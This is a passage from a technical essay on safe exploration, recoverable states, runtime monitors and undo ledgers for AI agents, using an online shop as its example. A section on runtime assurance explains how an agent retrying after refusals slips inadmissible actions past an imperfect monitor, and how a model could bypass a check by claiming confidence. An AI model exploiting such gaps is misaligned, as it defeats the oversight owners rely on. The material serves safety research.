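An agent can also explore safely if it starts somewhere safe and never goes anywhere it may be unable to return from. Moldovan and Abbeel define a policy as δ-safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random moment, a return policy would bring it home with probability at least δ. Home is the target set, and the return policy is the fallback. Three of their counterexamples show how easily such a definition can fail when the dynamics are uncertain.

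Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety belongs to policies rather than to states. In their small example, two policies take the same action in the same state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap because it repeats a risky move indefinitely. In the shop, suppose that each bulk edit has a 1% chance of causing permanent loss. The shop looks the same before every edit, but an agent that makes 500 edits will almost certainly cause a permanent loss. A set of states can still describe this if the state includes how much of the allowed risk the agent has already used, much as Hobbs and colleagues count a spacecraft's remaining fuel as part of its state.

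An agent may have no safe way to recover even if recovery is possible in every world it might be in, because it does not know which world that is. Suppose a shop has two backups, one good and one corrupt, and restoring the corrupt one overwrites the good one. Recovery is possible whichever backup is good, but if the agent cannot tell them apart, no single procedure is safe. Each state in a recoverable set must therefore have one fallback that works in enough of the worlds that fit the evidence.

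The last counterexample is a restore script that either always works or never does, with equal probability. Averaged over the two possibilities, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. A planner that applied this average to each attempt independently would calculate a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The true chance is 50%, because a script that fails once will fail every time.

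Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easy to compute. They plan with the average dynamics but subtract a penalty for uncertainty at each step. Every policy that meets this condition is δ-safe, though some δ-safe policies don't meet it.

They simulated a rover on a map of a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could not climb steep slopes, so it could get stuck in craters. The table shows how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps, in the researchers' units.

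| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much. Safe exploration was impossible when the required probability of safety was 1.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, build an explicit set of states. Their agent knows exactly how its actions move it around, but not which states are safe. Each state has a safety score r(s), and the state is safe if the score is at least h. The agent begins in a small set of states known to be safe, called the seed, and expands it in rounds:

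1. It uses noisy measurements to calculate a lower bound l(s′) on the score of each state s′ in the current set.
2. It certifies a new state s if some s′ in the set satisfies l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the two states and L is the most the score can change per unit of distance.
3. It keeps s only if it can reach s in one step from the current set and get back through certified states.
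4. Among the states whose measurement might expand the set, it travels to the one it is least certain about, measures the score there and starts again.

For example, if the lower bound at one state is 8, the threshold is 5 and the score can change by at most 1 per metre, every state within three metres passes step 2. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with a chosen high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and finds everything it could safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy. At every round the set is, again with high probability, an inner approximation, and it grows as evidence arrives.

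They tested the method on a smaller patch of Martian terrain, 120 metres by 70, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover could not leave. Their agent explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. Without step 3, it soon got stuck in a place with no safe way out. When they kept the return requirement but dropped the safety test, the agent crossed the crater's rim and eventually attempted an unsafe move. The experiment used looser confidence bounds than the theorem requires, aimed at safety in each round rather than over the whole run. It therefore shows that the method is practical but does not test the full guarantee.

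Both methods depend on learning about a state before entering it. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover measures the ground ahead, and Turchetta and colleagues' agent infers the safety of a square from its neighbours. Without this advance information, neither agent could safely leave its starting point.

### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

An agent can instead ask someone who already knows. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what to do. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is the mentor's probability of doing so minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people learn only whether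 a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

Asking a mentor does not help much unless answers carry over from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that in situation x, taking the mentor's action for another situation x′ instead of the mentor's action for x changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Even then, an agent that asks in only a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

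The proof divides the possible situations into many narrow sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. A wrong action near the middle of a section carries a small risk, limited by the section's width. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1, a wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that has asked for help in 1,000 sections must guess in the rest, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Its chance of getting through all million steps is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor never fails.

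The result improves if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class the agent knows, and that the class is simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to handle. Their agent follows such an algorithm, but asks the mentor whenever the current situation is far from every situation in which the mentor recommended the action the agent is about to take. The algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and because the agent asks in unfamiliar situations, each mistake does limited harm. As the number of steps grows, both the agent's extra risk relative to the mentor and the share of steps it spends asking go to zero.

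The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn reward, in worlds with irreversible changes and no resets. According to Plaut and colleagues, two earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. Their guarantee allows infinitely many states, because an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

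The drawback is that the bound on the number of questions grows with n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring other factors, the bound for T steps is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

| Dimensions | Questions allowed by the bound in a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 178,000 |
| 10 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 934,000 |

With 100 dimensions, the bound would allow the agent to ask on 93% of the steps. The bound is a worst-case limit, and an agent might ask far less often. But the theorem guarantees little reduction in questions within a million steps unless a few variables describe the owner's business well.

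The guarantee also depends on the mentor, since the agent ends up nearly as safe as whoever it asks. For high-stakes work, Plaut and colleagues suggest not using an agent unless a mentor is available who is almost always safe. Cohen and colleagues compare mentors, who act themselves, with supervisors, who veto the agent's actions. A veto interferes less with the agent's work if the supervisor can recognise every dangerous action as it comes up. In complex environments, though, people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them, and may not recognise the danger when an agent proposes it.

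### Do similar digital states behave alike?

On Mars, the height of one square metre is a good guide to the height of the next. Digital work has no ready-made measure of distance under which nearby actions have similar effects. A command that empties the shop's test database may differ by one word from a command that empties the live one, so a measure of text similarity would place them close together, although the first is harmless and the second may be a disaster.

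Plaut and colleagues anticipate this objection with a medical example. If the risk of cancer rose sharply for any spot on an X-ray larger than 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would be similar in size but very different in danger, and a better description would place them far apart. Their agent needs only a way to tell how unfamiliar a situation is, which they consider easier to get than the better description, though still far from trivial. For the shop, however, a measure of familiarity has to separate the live database from the test one before anyone has shown the agent that the difference matters. If it doesn't, the agent will treat the live database as familiar and won't ask.

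The assumption is more plausible for quantities. A refund of £21 is about as risky as one of £20, and an email to 60 customers is only a little riskier than the same email to 50. An owner could start the agent on small refunds and expand the permitted range, as Turchetta and colleagues' rover expanded its map. Even here, risk can jump suddenly, for example at a limit above which the bank freezes the account. The designer can add such limits and the live/test distinction to the description by hand, but only the ones she thinks of.

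The certified-set method also requires knowing where each action leads, and the shop's agent often doesn't know this. The experiments described here used Martian terrain and gridworlds, so they don't test whether either assumption holds for work with files, payments and correspondence. The assumptions seem reasonable for narrow tasks with numerical limits, but doubtful for an agent that can do anything an office worker can.

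### Why a monitor must certify actions as a set

An agent in a well-understood environment may still not know the environment's current state. Monitors that test proposed actions on incomplete evidence will make mistakes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft from September 2026, shows how retries multiply these mistakes. The "generator" is whatever proposes actions, such as a language model.

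Suppose that a monitor wrongly approves an inadmissible action, one that would put recovery at risk, 5% of the time. The agent proposes such an action, gets a refusal, proposes a different one and carries on until something passes. If all its proposals are inadmissible and the monitor's errors are independent, the probability that one gets through within n tries is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. The agent needs no bad intentions, because trying again after a refusal is how planners normally work. If the errors are perfectly correlated, retries add nothing. Without any knowledge of how they are related, the limit for n tries is 5% times n, up to 100%. The 5% figure describes the monitor's verdict on a single proposal, but the owner needs the probability that any inadmissible action gets through.

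The paper's remedy is for the monitor to draw up a set of permitted actions before it considers any proposal, and to control the probability that the set contains even one inadmissible action. This is necessary and sufficient to control the error rate for every generator. If the agent carries out an inadmissible proposal, that proposal must have been in the set. Conversely, if the set contains an inadmissible action, some generator would pick it. The set's error rate therefore equals the worst error rate any generator could cause, so the owner can replace the language model without repeating the argument.

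The monitor can build such a set by permitting only actions that are admissible in every state its observations have not ruled out. The evidence has to cover the whole state at once, because thirteen independent measurements, each with 95% confidence, give a joint confidence of only 51%. Errors also add up over time. If the set has a 5% error rate at every step, the bound on the total risk reaches 100% after 20 steps. The paper recommends a single confidence statement that covers the whole run, followed by a fixed calculation of which actions to permit. The total risk is then at most the probability that the confidence statement fails plus the risk left in the fallback.

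The guarantee depends on two further assumptions. The "no-bypass" assumption requires every action to pass through the monitor, with the fallback taking over if the proposal isn't in the set. The generator must have no other way to act and no influence that could weaken the check. If the monitor skipped its test whenever the model claimed to be highly confident, a model could get any action through by making that claim. This is a strong requirement for a software agent with a command line, a browser and stored passwords, since each may offer a separate route to the same bank account. The theorem also covers only one monitor on one route, and the paper notes that several monitors on different routes would need a new analysis.

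The other assumption is that engineers have certified a fallback in advance. The fallback must keep the system safe, apart from a small known risk, when started from any state that the permitted actions can lead to. The draft gives no method for finding such a fallback or computing which actions are admissible, so it explains how to use a recoverable set that someone already has. It has no experiments, but its main proofs are short and easy to check.

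### When two states look alike

The same paper proves a limit that applies to every monitor. Suppose the shop's agent wants to delete the old customer database. In state x, the new database is complete and deletion is safe. In state x′, some rows in the new database are corrupt and can be repaired only from the old copy. Let α be the highest acceptable probability that the monitor permits an inadmissible action in x′. Let δ be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two states in the probability of any observable result.

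The monitor may permit deletion in x′ with a probability of at most α. It decides on the basis of what it observes, so its probability of permitting deletion in x can be higher by δ at most. Its usefulness, the probability that it permits the deletion when the deletion is safe, therefore satisfies

usefulness ≤ α + δ

If α is 0.05 and δ is 0.10, usefulness is at most 0.15, so even the best monitor must refuse a safe deletion at least 85% of the time.

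For example, suppose a spot check detects 10% of corrupt databases and never raises a false alarm, so δ is 0.10. A monitor that relies only on this check does worse than the limit. It can permit deletion in only about 5.6% of cases with no alarm, because permitting more would raise its error rate on corrupt databases above 5%.

More observation helps only if it distinguishes the two states. A row-by-row comparison of the databases would detect nearly all the corruption, bring δ close to 1 and remove the limit almost entirely. If everything the monitor can check is the same in both states, δ stays at zero however long it observes. Suppose the next step is safe only if a customer has not yet read a misleading email, and nothing records whether he has. A monitor with a 5% error rate can then permit that step at most 5% of the time.

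Safe operation is still possible under this limit. Engineers can sometimes rule out the dangerous state in advance, for instance by designing the migration so that it cannot alter a row. The agent can also choose an action that is safe in both states, such as archiving the old database instead of deleting it. If neither is possible, the monitor has to trigger the fallback. These options are much easier to arrange for a database than for a conversation, because the owner can back up her records but not a customer's beliefs.

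## Can the set be learned from simulated outcomes?

An agent that learns by acting in the real world may find a trap only by entering it. In a simulator, mistakes do no real damage, so the shop's agent could delete the simulated records a thousand times, and a neural network could learn from the results which states the agent can still recover from. Since 2025, researchers have tried this with robots that rely on camera images and with agents that read text.

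### Training a safety value function

A learned safety value function estimates from examples the number that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes on a grid. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns the agent's recent observations and actions into a list of numbers z, which stands in for the true world state x. The margin h(x) measures the distance from failure and is again negative inside the failure set. For a shop that must stay in credit, h could be the bank balance. The value V(z) is the lowest margin the agent will ever reach if it follows the best policy from z, and the estimated safe set contains every z with V(z) ≥ 0. In the shop example, a V(z) of £300 means that some policy keeps at least £300 in the account indefinitely, while a V(z) of −£50 means that even the best policy will at some point leave the account £50 overdrawn.

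Nobody can try every policy to the end, so training uses a Bellman equation, which links each value to the next one:

V(z) = max over actions of min{ h(x⁺), E[V(z⁺)] }

Here x⁺ and z⁺ are the world state and the encoded history after the action, and E is the average over the action's possible outcomes. The simulator plays one step, the program computes the right-hand side from the network's current estimates, and training moves the left-hand side towards that value. After many repetitions, the estimates for states that lead to a failure also reflect that failure.

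The equation is not enough by itself, because it can have many solutions. Suppose that a state never changes and its margin is 5. The equation then reduces to V = min{5, V}, which is true for 5, but also for 2 and for −3. Training could settle on any of them. The usual remedy is a discounted version, with γ slightly below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ)·h(x) + γ·min{ h(x), max over actions of E[V(z⁺)] }

For the state that never changes, the only solution is now 5. In general, with γ = 0.99, each round of updates shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of estimates by at least 1%. This makes the update a contraction, so training converges on the same answer from any starting point.

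However, discounting distorts the answer. It treats each step as having a 1% chance of ending the run, with the present margin as the final result. A run that ends early avoids any failure that lies ahead. If the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure with a margin of −1, the discounted value is negative only when the failure is less than about 70 steps away, so states further back are wrongly counted as safe. For tasks with only a failure set, discounting therefore makes the estimated set too large. If the task also has a target set, discounting makes the estimated set too small, because a run that ends before reaching the target counts as a failure.

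### Failures that a robot can see

Learning the set is attractive in robotics because many failures are easy to recognise but hard to define. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm picking up an open bag of Skittles. If the arm yanks the bottom of the bag up too fast, the sweets will spill whatever it does next, even though none has fallen yet.

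Their filter learns two of the five ingredients from data. The dynamics come from a world model, a network that predicts the next encoded state from the current one and the robot's action. The failure set comes from a classifier trained on images that people or a simulator have labelled safe or failed, and the classifier's output serves as the margin. The value function is then learned entirely from the world model's predictions, so training it doesn't require more failures by the robot.

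Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The car has only three state variables, so they could compute the correct set on a grid for comparison. They trained the world model on 2,000 random drives. They report that their safety monitor scored 0.984 on F1, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and misses and equals 1 when there are none. Their filter also cut failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy that learned by imitation. On the real arm, the filter let a person steering by remote control grasp and move the bag freely, and corrected only the motions that would have caused a spill. It also worked with bag colours that were not in its training data.

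Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfect solution would come with a guarantee only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. They restarted the imagined runs from real recorded images and stopped them after 25 steps, because longer runs drift away from the model's training data.

The filter is also limited to the kinds of failure labeled in its training data. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user supply, at run time, an image of what the robot should avoid. The failure set is then every encoded state whose similarity to that image exceeds a calibrated threshold. This suits failures that an image can show, such as spills and collisions. For a broken promise to a customer, a written example might play the same role.

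### ReGuard

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, extended the method from robots to language-model agents. Their system, ReGuard, is an open one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, retrained so that its score for each possible action is a safety value, an estimate of the smallest margin still achievable after that action. If the main agent proposes an action with a score of zero or less, ReGuard substitutes the action with the highest score. ReGuard therefore serves as both the monitor and the fallback.

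In Pandya and colleagues' first test, the agent steers a simulated car past two obstacles. It reads the car's position, heading and distances as text and answers a multiple-choice question: left, straight or right. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the road, taken from the simulator rather than from a judgement of the agent's words. The researchers chose driving because a filter with direct access to the true state can serve as a standard of comparison, not because they propose that language models should drive cars. The table shows how each system did when it drove alone.

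| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned filter with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained to copy that filter's actions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

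ReGuard came within eight percentage points of the standard using only text. The fourth row shows the value of real outcomes. That model had the same kind of training as the one in the second row, but a language model judged whether each action was safe, and its judgments were poor. The general models in the table are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better without training.

ReGuard was much better at driving than at predicting whether its fallback could keep the car safe. Pandya and colleagues let the car take each proposed action, handed control to the fallback, and recorded whether the car stayed safe. ReGuard had approved 99% of the actions after which the fallback kept the car safe, but it had also approved 44% of the actions after which the fallback failed.

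Yet ReGuard's values agreed almost perfectly with those of the filter that had the true state, with an F1 score of 0.99. Both results can hold because the values approximate the viability kernel, while the fallback drives less skilfully and so has a smaller recoverable region, like the car with gentle brakes. If training solved the equation exactly, the two sets would coincide. Discounting cannot explain the gap between them, because in a task with a target set, like this one, it would have made ReGuard too cautious.

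A second experiment used ReGuard to guard three other models of increasing size, without retraining it for each, and let it intervene only when its monitor raised an alarm. It gave the highest success rate with all three. Pandya and colleagues compared it with a version of Llama Guard, an existing safety classifier, that they had retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation at the first sign of danger, an option a moving car doesn't have. Its success rate was no better than that of the unguarded models, and adding a good fallback barely helped. The monitor checked only one step ahead, so by the time it raised an alarm, the car often could no longer avoid a crash.

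### A shopping cart with an exact answer

The second task is closer to the work of an office agent. An agent must bring an online shopping cart under a budget of $50 before checkout, and it can remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts (87.5%), the same as GPT-4o with no extra training. The untrained Llama models succeeded with four or five (50% to 62.5%). Eight carts are too few to show whether ReGuard and GPT-4o differ in performance. Pandya and colleagues suggest that models may recover well without special training when a task resembles what is common on the web.

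The task is small enough to work out the recoverable set by hand. Suppose that the cart holds n items and the agent has k removals left. The cart is recoverable if its n − k cheapest items cost no more than $50 together. One of the test carts held seven items:

$14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99, $209.99

The two cheapest items cost $31.46 together, so the cart was recoverable. An unguarded Llama model first removed the items at $68.50 and $23.95, which left the cart recoverable. It then removed the cheapest item. Four items remained, with two removals left, and the two cheapest of these cost $50.99 together. That was 99 cents over the budget, so no sequence of removals could meet it. The model removed two more items and checked out at $118.98. ReGuard removed a different five items and finished at $40.94.

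The third removal looked like progress because it lowered the total, so a guard that checked whether each action lowered the bill would have approved it. The hand calculation works because the rules and prices are fixed and no other person is involved. The shop's agent would need a learned value to replace this calculation in exactly the cases where nobody could check the answer.

### People in the simulator

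In a third task, ReGuard gives written advice to a simulated human driver, played by another language model, who does the steering. One version of this driver is stubborn and does the opposite of the advice unless it sounds very urgent. When ReGuard stepped in only at dangerous moments, the ordinary driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and the stubborn driver's from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard gave advice on 62% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the stubborn one. With the stubborn driver, it learned to stress the danger and put the direction in capitals.

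This is some evidence that a learned fallback can work through other people, which matters for an agent whose main tool is email. But Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering action and tested only whether it could get the driver to comply. The driver was a language model with a one-line personality description, so the test measured only the fallback's influence over that model.

Pandya and colleagues name two limits of their method. It needs a simulator that produces reliable outcomes, which many kinds of agent work don't have, and ReGuard handles only one fixed definition of failure. The first limit is more serious for the shop, because someone would have to simulate the bank, the suppliers, and customers who reply, forward emails and dispute charges. The learned set won't reflect any harm the simulator leaves out.

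### States made of text or of behaviour

Two other approaches use the same mathematics without simulating the world, and their sets mean something different as a result.

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) treats a language model as a system whose state changes as it generates text. The state is the model's internal representation, at its twentieth layer, of the last word or word fragment. Failure means that an offensive-language classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, flags the text. The value function predicts whether the text will be flagged if nobody intervenes. In the terms used for machines, its safe set is the recoverable region of a fallback that does nothing.

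The monitor flagged offensive replies seven to ten words or word fragments before the offensive part. For the model Llama 2, it flagged 98.5% of the replies that would turn offensive, but also 25% of those that would not. Only 4% to 14% of that model's replies to the test prompts were offensive, so at least six alarms in ten would be false. When the monitor raises an alarm, a second mechanism tries small random changes to the internal state and keeps the one with the highest value. For prompts that had produced offensive text, this made 54% to 85% of the replies inoffensive, depending on the model, usually with some loss of coherence.

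For the shop, this set would miss the main danger. An email that politely tells 50 customers that their accounts are closed contains nothing offensive, so its state would count as far from failure. Once the agent sends the email, its text is also no longer the right state, because what matters then is who has read it. Karnik and Bansal note that their classifier covers only one kind of harm and say that their framework would work with others, but a better classifier would still judge the text rather than the consequences of sending it.

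*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) defines the state by the agent's behaviour. Its Agent Viability Framework keeps running statistics on three things: how far the agent's recent transactions and tool calls have drifted from their usual pattern, whether it treats groups of customers differently, and whether the system's own alarm thresholds have become unstable. The framework sets a limit for each and combines the distances to those limits in a weighted average, which gives an index between −1 and 1. It then extends a straight line through recent values of the index to forecast when it will reach zero. For example, an index of 0.6 that falls by 0.017 per second would reach zero in about 35 seconds.

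The forecast errs on the late side. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and distances of 0.8, −0.2 and 0.9, the index is 0.52, although the agent has already broken the second limit. Marín and Chaudhary call the estimate conservative because it can't come earlier than the first breach, but a monitor should err early. To get earlier warnings, they check each limit separately, and they use another check for sequences of actions. In their example, an agent attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, a pattern typical of fraud. The index stays in its safe range throughout, and a rule about sequences blocks the last transfer.

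Marín and Chaudhary also prove that their system's viability kernel is never empty. The proof adds every state in which the system has already stopped to the set of acceptable states. Stopping is always permitted, so the system can stay in the enlarged set by stopping when it reaches the edge. They call the theorem "deliberately weak", and they do not model what happens after the system stops. Under this definition, a shop whose migration halted halfway, with orders still arriving in both databases, is viable. Whether the system could avoid stopping depends on how fast the agent drifts, and they leave that as a hypothesis. The paper has no quantitative evaluation, only an analysis of known failures and two worked examples.

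### Does a learned set err on the cautious side?

A monitor needs an inner approximation of the set, but training does not produce one by itself, and several training errors make the set too large. The Bellman equation averages over possible results. If an action leads to a value of 10 nine times in ten and to −20 otherwise, the average is 7 and the action counts as safe, even though it fails one time in ten. Nakamura and colleagues mention that a designer could use the worst of several sampled results instead. Taking the maximum over actions also biases values upward, because it tends to select estimates that are too high. ReGuard's training method includes a standard correction that reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

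Keeping the agent away from the edge of the set would make such errors less harmful. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) does this by rewarding an agent for varying its actions and heavily penalizing failure. The agent cannot safely vary its actions in a state where only one is safe, so it learns to avoid such states. Beside a simulated cliff, a larger reward for variety led the agent to walk further from the edge and take longer to reach its goal. The trained policies also withstood more random interference with their actions than they had met in training. The method produces a cautious policy but no explicit set, so a monitor could not use it to check a proposed action.

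*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* uses statistical tests to check the set after training. For a filter like ReGuard, an engineer would run the fallback from random states that the network marks as safe, and raise the threshold for V until failures are rare enough. If the fallback succeeds from all 300 states drawn independently from a fixed set, she can say with 95% confidence that it fails from fewer than 1% of the set's states, because a worse set would pass all 300 draws less than 5% of the time. If she chose the threshold using the same draws, she needs to correct for that. Pandya and colleagues suggest that conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from test data, could provide guarantees for filters like theirs, but ReGuard has none. This kind of test would have exposed ReGuard's overconfidence, and a higher threshold might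 then have reduced it, but the set would have been smaller.

The certificate covers a share of states, drawn in a particular way, for one fallback in one simulator. The set can still contain unrecoverable states if they are rare among the draws. Random draws may resemble the states a car will meet on a track. But an agent's planner doesn't choose states at random, and the agent tends to hit the monitor's errors when it retries, so the 1% could account for much more than 1% of what the agent does.

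A network can give a confident value for a state unlike any in its training data, so some methods also detect unfamiliar states. A common approach is to train several copies of the world model and treat a state as unfamiliar when their predictions disagree. The designer sets a limit on disagreement that, say, 5% of ordinary states exceed. All states above the limit are added to the failure set, so the filter steers away from them.

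This guarantees a limit on the rate of false alarms on familiar states, but not on the share of dangerous unfamiliar states that go undetected, because copies trained on the same data can make the same mistake. For example, if the shop's simulator has no phone calls, every copy will predict that a second refund is harmless, whatever the owner has promised by phone.

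## Can a smaller set be certified by tracking what the agent has changed?

All the methods so far need some description of the world, such as a formula, a list of failures or a simulator, and nobody has a good one for the online shop. The shop's owner could instead try to certify a smaller set by starting from a state she trusts, recording every change the agent makes from then on, and checking that somebody can still reverse or offset each one.

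This record is an effect ledger. Let c be the trusted checkpoint and e₁ to eₙ the agent's effects since then. The ledger's recoverable set is

Led(c) = { x : x follows from c through effects e₁, …, eₙ, and each eᵢ has a recovery that still works from x }

The owner doesn't have to describe anything the agent hasn't touched, which removes most of the open world from the problem. But the set is smaller than the true recoverable set, because it leaves out every state that could be repaired only by means nobody wrote down. It also covers only the agent's own effects, so if the shop's only supplier is about to close, the ledger has no entry for that.

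### Sagas and compensation

Database engineers met this problem first. An ordinary database transaction either completes or leaves no trace, and it usually locks the records it uses until it ends. If it takes hours, the locks hold up everyone else. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing such a transaction into a saga, a series of short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each paired with a compensating transaction. If the saga fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

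T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A travel agency's saga might book a flight, then a hotel, then a car. If no car is available, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. This doesn't fully restore the starting state, because the airline may keep a fee, and another traveller may have missed the last seat while it was booked.

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe two systems that apply the idea to AI agents. SagaLLM generates compensating actions while it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions it has taken, and an undo agent reverts a batch of them depending on a measure of severity.

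Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use the saga tradition to ask how easily an agent can change course when its user changes the instructions halfway through. They separate what the agent knows, which software can always roll back by cutting its context short, from what the agent has done to the world. They then sort actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing.
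- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Deleting a new file undoes creating it.
- Compensable actions have no inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, as when a correction follows a mistaken email.
- Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of some data, have no affordable remedy.

If the new instructions conflict with a compensable action, the agent has to spend resources compensating for it. If they conflict with an irreversible action, the agent can't satisfy them in full. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions. In practice, they mean that after the action, only different tools, not a better model, can reduce the resources needed or the shortfall.

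Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of an agent's available tools that fall into the first two classes. They infer that in n steps the agent will take, on average, at least (1 − ρ)·n actions outside those classes. That holds only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. If 15 of an agent's 20 tools are in the first two classes, the formula gives an average of at least 50 actions outside them in 200 calls, but an agent that sends one email and otherwise only reads takes just one. A ledger avoids this problem because it counts effects instead of tools.

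### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions under which an agent can restore an earlier state exactly:

1. A version history or a copy made before the action contains the earlier state in full.
2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

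Each condition can fail on its own. A log of every change to the shop's customer accounts may satisfy the first, but the agent still can't restore the accounts if only the manager has permission to change them. A wrong price that appears on the website for an hour fails the third condition even if the shop has a perfect backup.

Waghmare and Sufi turn the conditions into five classes and apply them to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. A tool that the registry doesn't recognise goes into the most cautious class unless its own trusted description supports a less cautious one.

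| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state | 31 |
| R2 | A known action offsets the effect at a limited cost | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4 | Irreversible | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are in R4. These labels are drafts, and a review of 150 of them casts doubt on their accuracy. The reviewer rated 148 tools and agreed with the registry's labels for 75. He rated 67 as harder to reverse than their labels indicate, and only six as easier. The review included all 31 tools labeled restorable, and he agreed with that label for only one.

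The review doesn't measure accuracy, because Sufi himself was the reviewer and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. Some of the disagreement also comes from an unclear rule about notifications. If an agent edits a shared calendar and the software automatically alerts the guests, the registry's rating covers only the edit, while a stricter reader also counts the alert. The direction of the disagreement is still worrying for a ledger, because a label that makes an effect look easier to reverse than it is puts unrecoverable states into the set.

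Zhai and colleagues would also let a ledger contain an email to a customer, since the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended message to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rule, the shop's agent leaves the set when it sends its first email to a customer.

A tool's name also doesn't determine its class. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsent drafts and then tried to recover the text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and a rich-text editor came back empty in all three browsers. A ledger entry therefore has to describe the actual situation, including where the software keeps its drafts.

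### When an undo erases someone else's work

A correct copy of the old state is not enough to undo an agent's change if other people have kept working. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, then had a second writer edit it, and then tried three ways to remove the agent's edit. The table shows the results, which were the same for all four test files.

| Way to undo | No later edit | Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
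|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the saved file | Restored | Later edit lost | Later edit lost |
| Put back the saved file only if nobody has changed it since | Restored | No undo, later edit kept | No undo, later edit kept |
| Compare the saved, edited and current versions and merge them | Restored | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept | No undo, later edit kept |

A similar thing happened in SQLite, a small database program. The agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Undoing the agent's change by deleting the table also deleted that row, and the database matched its original state exactly. A test that compared the final state with the original would have passed this undo, although it destroyed someone's work.

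In Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, the registry's undo for a commit (a saved set of changes) is to step back by one commit. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, this removed hers from the branch and left the agent's in place. Her file was still on the disk but no longer part of the project's recorded history. A guard that first checked whether the branch had changed since the agent's commit blocked the undo and kept her commit.

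Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular claims, so the results don't show how often undos go wrong. They do show that each entry in a ledger needs two tests: whether the undo removes the agent's effect, and whether it preserves what others have done since. One undo in the SQLite tests passes both by writing back the old value only if the row still holds the agent's value. It restored the old value when someone had changed another row and did nothing when someone had changed the same row. When it does nothing, the agent's change stays until a person resolves the conflict, so other people's actions can also shrink the set.

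### A saved state may not be fit to return to

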